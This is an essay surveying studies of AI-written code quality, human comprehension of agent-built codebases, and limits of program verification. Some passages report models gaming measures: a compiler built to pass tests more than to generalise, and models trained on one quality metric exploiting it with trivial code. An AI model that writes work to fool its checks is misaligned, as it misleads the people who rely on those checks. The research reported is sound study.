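Model-written code scores about as well as human code for readability on short tasks. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) compared the two on the same tasks. For tasks from real projects, the models' versions had the higher readability score in 51.3% to 64.7% of comparisons, depending on the model. The advantage was less clear on puzzles from LeetCode, a site for practising programming. These scores are weak evidence of whether people understand the code, but they show that it looks ordinary.

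*Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) compared solutions written by models and humans using SonarQube, which looks for likely faults in code without running it. On Python tasks, the models' solutions had fewer bugs overall and would take less effort to fix. On competition-level problems, however, they sometimes had structural faults that the human solutions lacked.

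Earlier results were worse. Kadam (2026) reports in *Beyond Passing Tests* that Liu and others found style or maintainability problems in 1,930 of 4,066 ChatGPT solutions, though those models are long out of date. Kadam also tested thirteen current models and found that more capable models wrote more maintainable code.

### Extending the same program repeatedly

A short task ends before a bad design decision can cause trouble. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 36 problems, each with three to eight stages, for 196 stages in all. The agent writes a program for the first specification, then has to extend its own code for each later one. One problem starts with a tool for searching Python files. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scattered Python-specific code through its first version will have a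 lot to rewrite.

The researchers measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match a list of wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. To calculate it, they give each function a weight:

```
weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)
```

Cyclomatic complexity is roughly the number of branches plus one. Erosion is the share of a program's total weight in functions with complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with complexity 16 and 100 lines (weight 160) and ten functions with complexity 4 and 16 lines (weight 16 each, 160 together). Its erosion is 160/320, or 0.5. If an agent adds a feature by expanding the large function to complexity 20 and 144 lines, erosion rises to 240/400, or 0.6. If it instead writes two more small functions, erosion falls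 to about 0.45.

Orlanski and colleagues tested fifteen models, up to GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of complex functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, the main function in Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 lines to 240. It handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, where a person might have written one helper. Each pair is easy to read, but a maintainer has to compare all seven to be sure they behave alike.

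Across all stages, the agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 Python repositories. Both measures are proportions, so a program doesn't score worse just because it is longer. This suggests that the higher scores come partly from how the models write code, not only from how fast they produce it.

The comparison with people is somewhat unfair, though. The researchers wrote the list of wasteful patterns with agents' code in mind, so it may miss the bad habits of human programmers. They also compared new programs, which agents built in a few large steps, with projects that people had often maintained for years. No one reviewed the agents' work between stages.

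### The models of late 2026

An online leaderboard for the same benchmark, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, includes newer models. The effort setting controls how much computation a model uses. To pass a stage, a program must pass all of that stage's hidden tests, including those from earlier stages.

| | Erosion | Verbosity | Stages passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human repositories | 0.34 | 0.19 | |
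| Claude Opus 4.7, high effort | 0.76 | 0.48 | 8.2% |
| GPT 5.5, high effort | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.35 | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra-high effort | 0.50 | 0.24 | 12.8% |
| GPT 6 Astra, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.23 | 14.8% |
| GPT 6 Astra, extra-high effort | 0.56 | 0.16 | 16.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra-high effort | 0.47 | 0.24 | 13.3% |

The newer models write much less redundant code. At its highest listed setting, GPT 6 Astra was less verbose than the average human repository. Erosion, the share of a program's complexity found in its most complex functions, has improved less. At medium effort, it was still about 70% for Astra and Opus 5.5, about the same as the average for the earlier models. More effort lowered it for both, but GPT 6 Sol scored 0.75 even at extra-high effort.

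In November 2026 the leaderboard did not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. It also gives only averages over all stages, so it does not show whether the newer models' code still gets worse as it grows.

Another benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, uses a panel of language models to judge whether a solution is "tasteful". Ehrenberg (2026) reported in July that the three leading models, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each produced solutions judged tasteful on 34.7% of tasks. The panel's judgments may differ from a maintainer's, but the result is consistent with models writing code that works more often than it is well designed.

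### What happened in projects that adopted Cursor

Benchmarks leave out the people who review and repair a model's code. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied real projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with an agent that can change many files at once. It matched 806 GitHub repositories that had added a Cursor configuration file, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar repositories that had not, and compared how the two groups changed over time.

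Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Code quality also declined, and that decline lasted. On average, SonarQube warnings rose by 30% and the code's total cognitive complexity, which counts branches and loops and gives more weight to nested ones, rose by 42%. The share of duplicated lines didn't change significantly.

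Warnings and total complexity rise whenever a project grows, whoever writes the code. In a second analysis, He and colleagues modelled how codebase size, development speed and code quality affected one another from month to month. Growth in the codebase accounted for most of the rise in both warnings and complexity. After adjusting for that growth, they found that Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9%. A team that wrote as much code without Cursor would probably have had about as many warnings but slightly simpler code.

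The researchers attribute this 9% to the generated code being inherently more complex. But they couldn't see which lines Cursor had written, and a team may adopt such a tool just as it starts more complicated work. Many of the other projects probably used AI tools too, which would make the effect look smaller. The result was stronger where the people who had edited the Cursor configuration also made at least 80% of the commits (saved sets of changes), which makes coincidence less likely.

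### Duplicated code

GitClear, a company that sells tools for measuring developers' work, has published the best-known figures on code duplication. Its *AI Research Background* summarises an analysis of 211 million lines of code from 2021 to 2025. Copied and pasted code rose from 8% of changes to 18%, while moved code, a sign that someone is reorganising a program for reuse, fell from 25% to under 10%. LeadDev reports on a later study by GitClear and GitKraken, which covered 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026 and found duplication 81% higher than in the period before AI tools.

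GitClear benefits when managers worry about code quality, and its chief executive wrote the later report. A trend over several years also can't separate the effect of AI from other changes in the industry. In a study with a comparison group, He and colleagues found no significant rise in duplication, although they measured it differently and over a shorter time.

In January 2026, GitClear reported that individual developers who used AI heavily produced nine times as much churn (roughly, code that is soon rewritten or deleted) as non-users. But they also produced four to ten times as much code that lasted, so the proportion of churn may have been much the same in both groups. Harding (2026) adds in *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output* that senior engineers and startup teams often adopt these tools first, so heavy users differ from other developers in more than their use of AI.

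### Changes submitted by agents

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examines whether agents' code was reversed after projects accepted it. The study covers 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from five agents and 4,027 from people, submitted between December 2024 and July 2025. Within 90 days, 11.5% of the human changes had apparently been reversed, compared with 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Devin. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ significantly from the human rate.

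The agents also had different styles. Comments made up 7.6% of the added lines in the median change from Claude Code and 6.5% in the median change from Copilot, while the median changes from Codex, Devin and people had none. Claude Code's changes were more deeply nested than the others. Knowing which agent wrote the code may therefore help a maintainer more than knowing only that an agent did.

For each change, Kraishan also counted later commits to the file it had affected most, then divided by the number of lines in the whole change. By this measure, Claude Code's changes needed the least follow-up work of any group, with a median of 0.5 commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people. But Claude Code's median change was 495 lines long, and people's was 52. With the same number of later commits, a change of 495 lines would score about ten times lower than one of 52. The measure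 therefore can't show that Claude Code's changes were easier to maintain.

Kraishan identified reversals from the wording of commit messages, so some of the reversals may have undone a different change to the same file. People may also have given each agent different work. Still, the results don't support the fear that projects would soon have to throw out most of what agents wrote.

### Giving the code to another developer

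Unlike these studies, *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) timed people working on code. Its two-part experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first part, developers added a feature to a small Java application for finding recipes, about half of them with an AI assistant. In the second, 75 other developers each received one of the resulting versions at random and added another feature without AI.

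The median time was 136 minutes for code written with an assistant and 173 minutes for code written without one, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.56). The plausible effect of using an assistant ranged from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The researchers wanted 128 people for the second part but had 75, so they could reliably detect only a large effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence that code written with an assistant is not much harder to maintain, but weak evidence that the two kinds of code are equally easy to maintain.

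The finished programs scored 8.49 and 8.44 out of 10 on CodeHealth, a measure of maintainability. Borg works for CodeScene, which makes CodeHealth, but the completion times don't depend on that measure.

Borg and colleagues found that developers who extended AI-assisted versions of the code made an already complex method worse in 55% of cases, compared with 31% for versions written without AI. They were less likely to introduce another common fault, passing many bare numbers and strings between methods (8% compared with 26%). In the first part of the study, four people using AI each added more than 2,000 lines, while nobody without AI added more than 660. One of them added 10,788 lines to an application of about 2,500, though roughly 90% of these were comments, tests and a library.

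### Why the trial and the repositories disagree

The developers in the trial inherited code with one new feature. In SlopCodeBench, the programs had an average of 3.6 complex functions after the first stage and 23.7 after the last, so a developer who took over after the first stage would have missed most of the decline. He et al. followed projects for months, long enough for small faults to add up.

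The studies also measured different things, and a complexity score doesn't measure a maintainer's time. The extra complexity in the AI-assisted Java code didn't detectably slow maintainers over a couple of hours, though it may matter over a longer period. He et al. found that projects tended to add fewer lines of code in the month after their complexity or warnings rose.

The studies also differed in how closely people supervised the models. One developer in the trial, with 30 years of experience, constantly reminded the assistant to follow current best practice and pointed out poor code until it produced something better. Participants mostly used GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor in late 2024, and none handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. The agents in SlopCodeBench had no such supervision, and the amount probably varied a lot among the projects that adopted Cursor. The trial's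 findings therefore apply mainly to code that a professional has supervised closely, a shrinking share of what models write.

### When the next maintainer is also an agent

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents have trouble building on their own code. They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Each agent made the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier code and once from its own. The agents ran on GPT-5.6-Luna or DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

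Agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer of these later tasks when they started from their own code rather than the developers' code. The gap came mainly from bugs they had left behind. In 68% of cases, their code already failed tests for an earlier change, and they hardly ever fixed it. In one project, an agent split some input into lines incorrectly, then reused the faulty logic in the next task and failed that too. When the agents' earlier code passed all its tests, they did about as well with it as with the developers' code.

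The structure of the agents' code did not hinder other agents, at least over three changes. Pan and colleagues also examined the code's length, complexity and other properties, and none predicted which earlier changes would hinder the next task. These findings don't show whether the same is true for people, who can hold far less code in memory at once than an agent can.

### Asking for clearer code

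The simplest remedy is to tell the model which verbose and over-engineered habits to avoid. When Orlanski and colleagues tried a prompt that did this, GPT 5.5's erosion and verbosity scores both fell to 0.21, which is better than the average human repository on erosion and close to it on verbosity. But GPT 5.5 then passed 18 of the 196 stages instead of 29. Across the three models they tried, the pass rate fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The prompt mostly made programs cleaner at the start without slowing their later decline, although GPT 5.4's code did improve from start to finish.

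A general request for quality may not improve the code. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve model-written code and tested ten of the techniques on four models. With a single attempt per task, asking for good code increased the number of problems an analyzer found and barely changed complexity. Unlike the prompt in SlopCodeBench, such a request doesn't necessarily tell the model which habits to avoid.

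Kadam found that much of the apparent success of many techniques came from extra computation. A simple alternative is to have the model write several versions of the code and keep the one that ranks best, partly on an analyzer's score. In a comparison of 66 published techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B, only one clearly beat this method at the technique's own main goal, and that result could be due to chance.

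Giving the analyzer's warnings back to the model and asking for corrections reduced the warnings further, but another language model rated the resulting code lower. Correctness also fell by up to 9.94 percentage points on HumanEval+, a standard set of short problems. That loss may be misleading, because models have probably seen these problems in training. On contests held after the models' training ended, none of the techniques clearly changed correctness.

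Cleaning up finished code is another option. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) describes repeatedly asking Codex and Claude Code to refactor a program, or restructure it without changing what it does. With all five models, the code reached SonarQube's highest maintainability rating. Complexity and other faults fell sharply after the first request and very little after that, so a single pass may be worthwhile.

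Developers could also reward clarity during training. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) finds that people understood their code better when agents wrote it more simply, and suggests using readability measures to train agents. This carries a risk, because models in Kadam's review that were trained on a single automated measure of quality learned to exploit it, in some cases by writing trivial code. Readers also don't always agree on what is clear. *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* (2026) gives an example in which three people's requests had shaped a piece of code and a fourth person still wanted it to be more readable. A reward based on how well people answer questions about a model's code would be harder to exploit, but collecting the answers would take people's time.

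## Whether anyone understands a codebase that agents wrote

Code can be tidy, well named and free of duplication without anyone understanding it, since understanding depends on what people have read and learned. Coding agents make this more likely because they write code faster than people can read it.

### Reading a million lines

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product that grew to about a million lines in five months. The Codex agent wrote all of it, including the tests and documentation. Three engineers directed the work at first, and the team grew to seven.

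Reading all the code carefully would have taken the three people almost all of their working time. Jason Cohen, whose company sold code review software, analysed reviews at Cisco in 2006 and found that people were best at catching faults when they read fewer than about 400 lines an hour. At 400 lines an hour, reading a million lines once takes 2,500 hours, and three people working eight hours a day have about 2,600 hours between them in five months. They would have needed even more time because agents also rewrite code, and someone would have to read the new version too.

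Measurements of people reading unfamiliar code give an even longer estimate. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had participants search an unfamiliar Java method for planted errors. Participants took just over four minutes on average and found 67% of the errors. A million-line system made up of 20-line methods would contain 50,000 methods, and reading each one once at this speed would take about 3,400 hours. The reader would still miss about a third of such errors and would have studied each method only in isolation.

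### Who reviews the code now

*Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code, had not written any code for more than two months. By April, AI was generating 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers then reviewed it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*.

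In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, and that engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code as before 2025. The share can vary widely between teams. Anthropic's chief executive had earlier given a figure of 90%, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this applied to a minority of teams and that the average was closer to 50%.

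An engineer who ships eight times as much code but spends the same hours reviewing it can give each line an eighth as much attention. Anthropic uses an automated reviewer based on Claude, which in a retrospective analysis would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Catching bugs this way makes the software safer but doesn't help anyone understand it.

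Review is also a bottleneck elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that after the firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review code that those agents had written.

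### A repository arranged for agents

At OpenAI, people could review the agents' changes but didn't have to, and agents did almost all the reviewing. The team optimised the repository "first for Codex's legibility", by which Lopopolo means that an agent should be able to work out what it needs from the files alone. An agent can't consult a colleague's memory, so the team stored design documents, plans and decision logs next to the code. A file of about 100 lines lists where to find everything else. The team had first tried one large instruction file, but it crowded out the task and quickly went out of date.

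The engineers also set the code's structure early. Within each business area, code can depend on other code in only one direction through a fixed series of layers, from data types to the user interface. Automatic checks enforce this, along with naming rules and limits on file size.

Much of this would help a human reader too. A log of decisions can explain why an invoicing program waits 30 days before sending a reminder. Other choices suit agents better than people. The team sometimes had Codex rewrite part of a public software library instead of using the original, so that the agent could inspect and change the code. A programmer who already knew the original would have to learn the replacement.

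The agents copied bad patterns as well as good ones, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They later wrote their preferences down as rules, and background agents now look for violations and propose fixes. A person can review most of these fixes in under a minute.

Hundreds of people at OpenAI have used the product. Lopopolo gives no defect count and says the team doesn't know whether the design will stay coherent over several years. The engineers chose the layers and rules, so they can presumably explain the overall design, but Lopopolo doesn't say whether any of them could explain a file picked at random.

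### A compiler that an expert could explain

Anthropic's best-known experiment of this kind gave the agents less supervision but much clearer tests. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a C compiler in the programming language Rust. They produced 100,000 lines in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

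Carlini worked mainly on the tests and the agents' environment. When every agent got stuck on the same bug while compiling Linux, Carlini added a test that compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest, which was most of them, with GCC. If the kernel failed, the new compiler must have mishandled one or more of its files, and the agents could narrow down which. They could then fix different bugs in parallel, and no person had to understand the compiler.

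The compiler still has known defects. It relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on x86 processors. Its own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a runnable program, are unreliable. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisation turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of its limitations but did not fully succeed, and new features and fixes frequently broke existing features. Carlini, who used to test software for security flaws, was uneasy about programmers deploying code they had never personally verified.

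Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, was outside the project but read the code and its history and understood them well enough to explain the design and predict some of its behaviour on new inputs. *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) describes a classic textbook structure in the first major commit, with concepts that LLVM developers would recognise immediately. The major parts also had good design documents. Lattner noticed that several choices seemed aimed at passing tests instead of building general abstractions, and concluded that the compiler would not work well far beyond its test suite. The compiler's bug tracker appeared to confirm this.

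This success depended on Lattner recognising the design. Universities teach the standard structure of a compiler, and he has spent much of his career building compilers. A company's internal software may have no textbook design to recognise. Lattner was also describing the architecture, and someone who wants to change a particular function safely needs to know that function in much more detail.

### What people learn when an assistant writes the code

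*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the best-known experiment on this question. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 developers to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged about 50%, roughly 15 to 17 percentage points below the other group (the published figures vary slightly). They finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

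The gap was largest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without the assistant learned by running into more errors and fixing them. Those with the assistant used it in six main ways:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from it, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
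| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to debug or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The top score comes from only two people. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so those who scored well may have been more interested in learning. The overall difference between the two groups is more reliable, because the researchers assigned people to them at random and had seen a similar drop in a pilot with 20 people.

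*(Im)Paired Programming* tested whether people understood their own programs, whereas the quiz tested knowledge of a library. Fifty-four computer science students built a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their files, while others had a chatbot that provided only short, generic snippets. The agent's users finished faster and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about their own code. Everyone then had to extend their game using only the chatbot. The agent's users did little better than the others, even though they had started with better code, and *(Im)Paired Programming* attributes this to their weaker understanding.

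Oertel and colleagues found a smaller loss. Their 35 participants wrote one method themselves and produced another with a chat assistant. They later found 88.5% of the errors planted in their own code and 80% of those in the assisted code. The assistant saved them about ten minutes of programming, and searching the assisted code for errors took only 30 seconds longer, so using it was worthwhile for a single method. But an engineer who never reads the agents' code is more like the participants when they searched an unfamiliar method. They found 67% of the errors in it and took twice as long as they did with their own code.

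Other results are mixed. Oertel and colleagues mention an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension between people who did and did not use AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mostly among people who had used it to explain concepts. The harm seems to come mainly from having the assistant do the work, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the overall effects because people chose how to use the assistant.

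### Comprehension debt

Programmers use "technical debt" for shortcuts that save time now but add work later. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) defines a similar idea, comprehension debt, as code that developers accept before they can explain, modify and maintain it safely. One developer in that study dealt with bugs by asking AI to analyse and fix them, then running the tests again, which kept the software working but didn't help anyone understand it better.

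Not understanding the code may become a problem only when the agent can't fix the next bug. Carlini's agents reached a point where their repairs kept breaking other features, and anyone who wanted to take over would have had to learn 100,000 lines of code. The same problem can occur on a much smaller scale. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) quotes a student who struggled with even the simplest syntax when trying to change the code.

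Researchers have rarely measured this debt directly so far. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey about reviewing AI-written changes, says it can't establish whether those changes build up more of it. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) suggests possible measures, including how accurately people trace code, how well they handle later change requests, and whether several team members can explain a generated component. Nobody seems to have published such results for an entire agent-written codebase. A team could get a rough estimate by picking 20 files at random, asking two engineers to predict the effect of changing a particular line, and then making the change to check.

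### Can people just ask the agent?

An agent can explain any part of the code when someone needs it, so perhaps nobody has to understand it in advance. This argument is strong when the questions are specific. In the experiments by Doria and colleagues, the best models explained small programs without names about as well as skilled people did, and in a fraction of the time. An agent with the original code, documentation and decision logs has more to work from.

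Someone who doesn't know the code may not notice a mistake in an agent's explanation of it. They also have to know what to ask. A maintainer might get an accurate account of one function without learning that a distant part of the program relies on its current behaviour. A good agent may mention this unprompted, but the maintainer can't easily tell when it has left something out.

People may not learn much from the explanations either. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64% on the comprehension questions, about the same as students who pasted the task's requirements into their prompts (65%). Six students are too few for a firm conclusion. The two people with the highest average in Shen and Tamkin's study had also asked for explanations.

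### Large systems that people wrote

Large human-written systems are also too big for one person to understand. The Linux kernel, for example, has tens of millions of lines. But people wrote most of those lines and other people reviewed them, so knowledge of the system is spread across many developers. When agents both write and review the code, there may be parts that no person has ever read.

The difference shrinks as a human-written system ages, because its authors forget things or leave. Many companies depend on old software whose authors retired long ago. Naur would have called such programs dead, but companies keep them running, often at considerable expense. A system that agents wrote could start out in this condition. It could also grow much faster, since people who write code by hand can only add lines as fast as they type. They also learn something about the code as they write it.

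### Code that people aren't meant to read

If people rarely read the code, writing it in a language designed for them may seem wasteful. In February 2026, Elon Musk predicted that by the end of the year AI would produce machine code without using a programming language. In 2024, Zhensu Sun and colleagues proposed a more modest change. They designed SimPy, a version of Python with a more compact grammar for language models, which cut the number of tokens needed by about 10% to 14%. Software can translate SimPy to and from ordinary Python, so people can still read the programs.

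OpenAI's experience is an argument against inventing a language just for models. Lopopolo found that agents often work best with "boring" technologies, partly because they are stable and well represented in training data. A new language would have little existing code for models to learn from, although models could generate more. Plenty of machine code exists, but it lacks the names, types and module boundaries that help both agents and people.

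Lattner expects staff at Modular, an AI software company, to understand code they produce with AI as deeply as code they write by hand. He also argues that clear interfaces and documentation make AI more useful. His standard limits how much code a team can accept, whereas OpenAI's team accepted code that no person had reviewed. The standard would be much harder to meet if AI wrote machine code directly.

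## What can be proved about a program nobody understands

A proof can cover every possible input to a program, as the following one does for the square-root function f. Before every round of the loop, a equals 2b + 1, and n + b² equals the original input, N. Both facts hold at the start, when a is 1, b is 0 and n is N. Each round takes 2b + 1 away from n and raises b by one, which adds 2b + 1 to b², so the sum stays the same. The loop ends when n is less than 2b + 1. At that point N is at least b² but less than b² + 2b + 1, which is (b + 1)², so b is the square root rounded down.

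Programmers call a fact that holds before every round an invariant. This one also explains why f works, but a proof doesn't have to explain anything to people. A computer can check an invariant with thousands of terms that mean nothing to anyone. A team that inherited a large synthesized program might settle for such a proof, but no tool can work out, for every program and every claim about its behaviour, whether the claim is true.

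### Rice's theorem

In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary program has a given property, if the property depends only on what a program computes and some programs have it while others lack it. This result is called Rice's theorem. A property depends only on what a program computes if any two programs with the same output for every input either both have it or both lack it. "Never outputs 7" is such a property, and "has fewer than ten lines" is not.

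The proof builds on Alan Turing's result of 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. (If one could, someone could write a program that applies the algorithm to its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.) Suppose that a tool could always tell whether a program never outputs 7. Take any program P that needs no input, and write this:

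```
def g(x):
    run P, ignoring anything it outputs
    return 7
```

If P stops, g returns 7 for every x. If P runs forever, g never reaches its last line, so it outputs nothing. By determining whether g ever outputs 7, the tool would therefore determine whether P stops. Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for every P, so the tool can't exist.

The same argument works for any other property of this kind. A program that runs forever on every input either has the property or lacks it, and we can choose a program Q for which the opposite is true. If g returns Q(x) instead of 7, then g behaves like Q if P stops and like the endless program if P doesn't.

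The proof does not depend on who or what wrote P, so the theorem applies equally to hand-written and synthesized code and is no reason to trust one over the other. A person who judges programs by a fixed procedure will fail on some of them, just as a tool will.

It also doesn't prevent anyone from proving a fact about one particular program, as the proof for f shows. It rules out only a single method that works for all programs. Even a general tool can avoid mistakes if it sometimes answers "unknown". A crude tool could answer "never outputs 7" when every return statement gives a fixed number other than 7, and "unknown" otherwise. It would always be right, but it would rarely be useful because it would answer "unknown" for most programs. Better tools do so less often on the programs people care about.

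### Finite programs that take too long to check

Real computers have limited memory, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't apply to them. A program that receives no further input and has a fixed amount of memory has a finite number of possible states. A tool could run the program until it either stops or returns to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat forever. But 100 bytes of memory have 2⁸⁰⁰ possible states, which is more than 10²⁴⁰.

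Testing every input also becomes impractical as inputs get larger. Massalin's quick test of signum tried only inputs between −1024 and 1024, but a modern computer could try all 4.3 billion in seconds. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ inputs, and testing them at a billion a second would take about 10²² years.

Solvers save time by reasoning about many inputs at once. They turn the question "can this program output 7?" into a logical formula whose variables are the bits of the input, then look for values that make the formula true. Engineers use solvers on formulas with millions of variables, but no known method is fast on every formula. The exponential time hypothesis was a long-standing conjecture that, in the worst cases, each extra variable multiplies the solving time by at least some fixed factor. AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved it in October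 2026, as AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported.

The worst-case time can therefore grow more slowly than researchers had assumed, though perhaps still far too fast to be practical. The P versus NP question, still open at the beginning of December 2026, is whether that time can be kept to a fixed power of the number of variables. Most experts expect the answer to be no. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson lowered his odds that the answer is no from 97% to 95% after the October result, then raised them to 96% after a related proof in November (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). If most experts are right, some bounded programs will still take too long to check, however good the solvers become.

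### Five states and 47 million steps

A program doesn't have to be large to be hard to predict. A Turing machine, the simplest standard model of a computer, moves along an endless strip of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step it reads one cell, writes a symbol there, moves one cell left or right and enters a new state. Here is a complete machine with five states, which starts in state A on a strip of zeros:

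| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, state B | write 1, go left, state C |
| B | write 1, go right, state C | write 1, go right, state B |
| C | write 1, go right, state D | write 0, go left, state E |
| D | write 1, go left, state A | write 1, go left, state D |
| E | stop | write 0, go left, state A |

Each line of the table is easy to understand, but few people would guess from reading it that the machine stops after exactly 47,176,870 steps. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the machine in 1989. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that no other five-state machine runs longer and then stops. The Busy Beaver value S(n) is the greatest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before stopping, so S(5) is 47,176,870. Allen Brady had predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove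 this.

There are about 16.7 trillion possible five-state tables. Blanchard and colleagues reduced them to 181,385,789 by leaving out those that differ only in the names of the states or in instructions that the machine never reaches. They then ran each one through a series of programs called deciders, which return "halts", "doesn't halt" or "unknown". Most of the deciders look for a set of situations that includes the starting one and none in which the machine stops, and that the machine cannot leave. Such a set is an invariant, like the one for f, but a program finds it and nobody has to read it.

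No decider could settle thirteen of the machines, so they needed individual proofs. One behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into an endless loop, so simulation alone would never have revealed the loop. The formal proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long, although the machine's table has only ten entries. Blanchard and colleagues call these machines "non-human-engineered algorithms" that people could find only by exploring. That description also fits much of the code that enumerators produce.

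Earlier attempts show why the team used a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a formal proof. In 1983 Brady published a proof that S(4) is 107. For the last few machines, Brady read through long printouts of their behaviour and determined "to the author's satisfaction" that none would stop. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev released a program that appeared to settle all but 43 of the five-state machines. The program was about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal, and other researchers found its results hard to confirm. One of Georgiev's techniques later became central to the full proof, but only after the collaborators simplified it and proved it correct in the proof assistant Coq. People had to understand the method, but not its output on each of 181 million machines.

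### Understanding without proof

Researchers don't know how to answer some questions about six-state machines. They analysed one called Antihydra and found that it carries out a simple calculation. Starting from 8, it repeatedly multiplies the current number by 3, subtracts 1 if the result is odd, and then halves it. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. The machine stops if the sequence ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. The first eight numbers include two odd and six even.

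If odd and even numbers occur about as randomly as coin flips, Antihydra will almost certainly run forever. Blanchard and colleagues put the chance that it ever stops at about 4.84 × 10⁻²²⁴³⁹⁴³⁹⁵. But they have no proof, and they expect one to be very hard to find because the calculation resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture, a well-known unsolved problem about halving even numbers and tripling odd ones. In late November 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still listed the sixth Busy Beaver value as unsolved, with Antihydra as one of the obstacles.

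Antihydra is well understood by most ordinary standards. People can describe what it does in a few sentences, calculate any stage of it and explain why it probably never stops, but they can't prove that it never stops. The deciders, by contrast, settled machines that people don't understand.

Limits on the input can sometimes make up for a missing proof. Computers have checked that the Collatz process reaches 1 from every starting number up to 2⁷¹. If a synthesized program only starts a Collatz loop from 64-bit numbers, its owner therefore knows the loop will finish, provided the later values don't overflow.

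Sometimes the missing proof comes from mathematics. Blanchard and colleagues mention a machine with 744 states that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is false. Aaronson notes that Anthropic released a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis in November 2026. It follows that the machine never stops, and reaching this conclusion didn't require anyone to re-examine its table.

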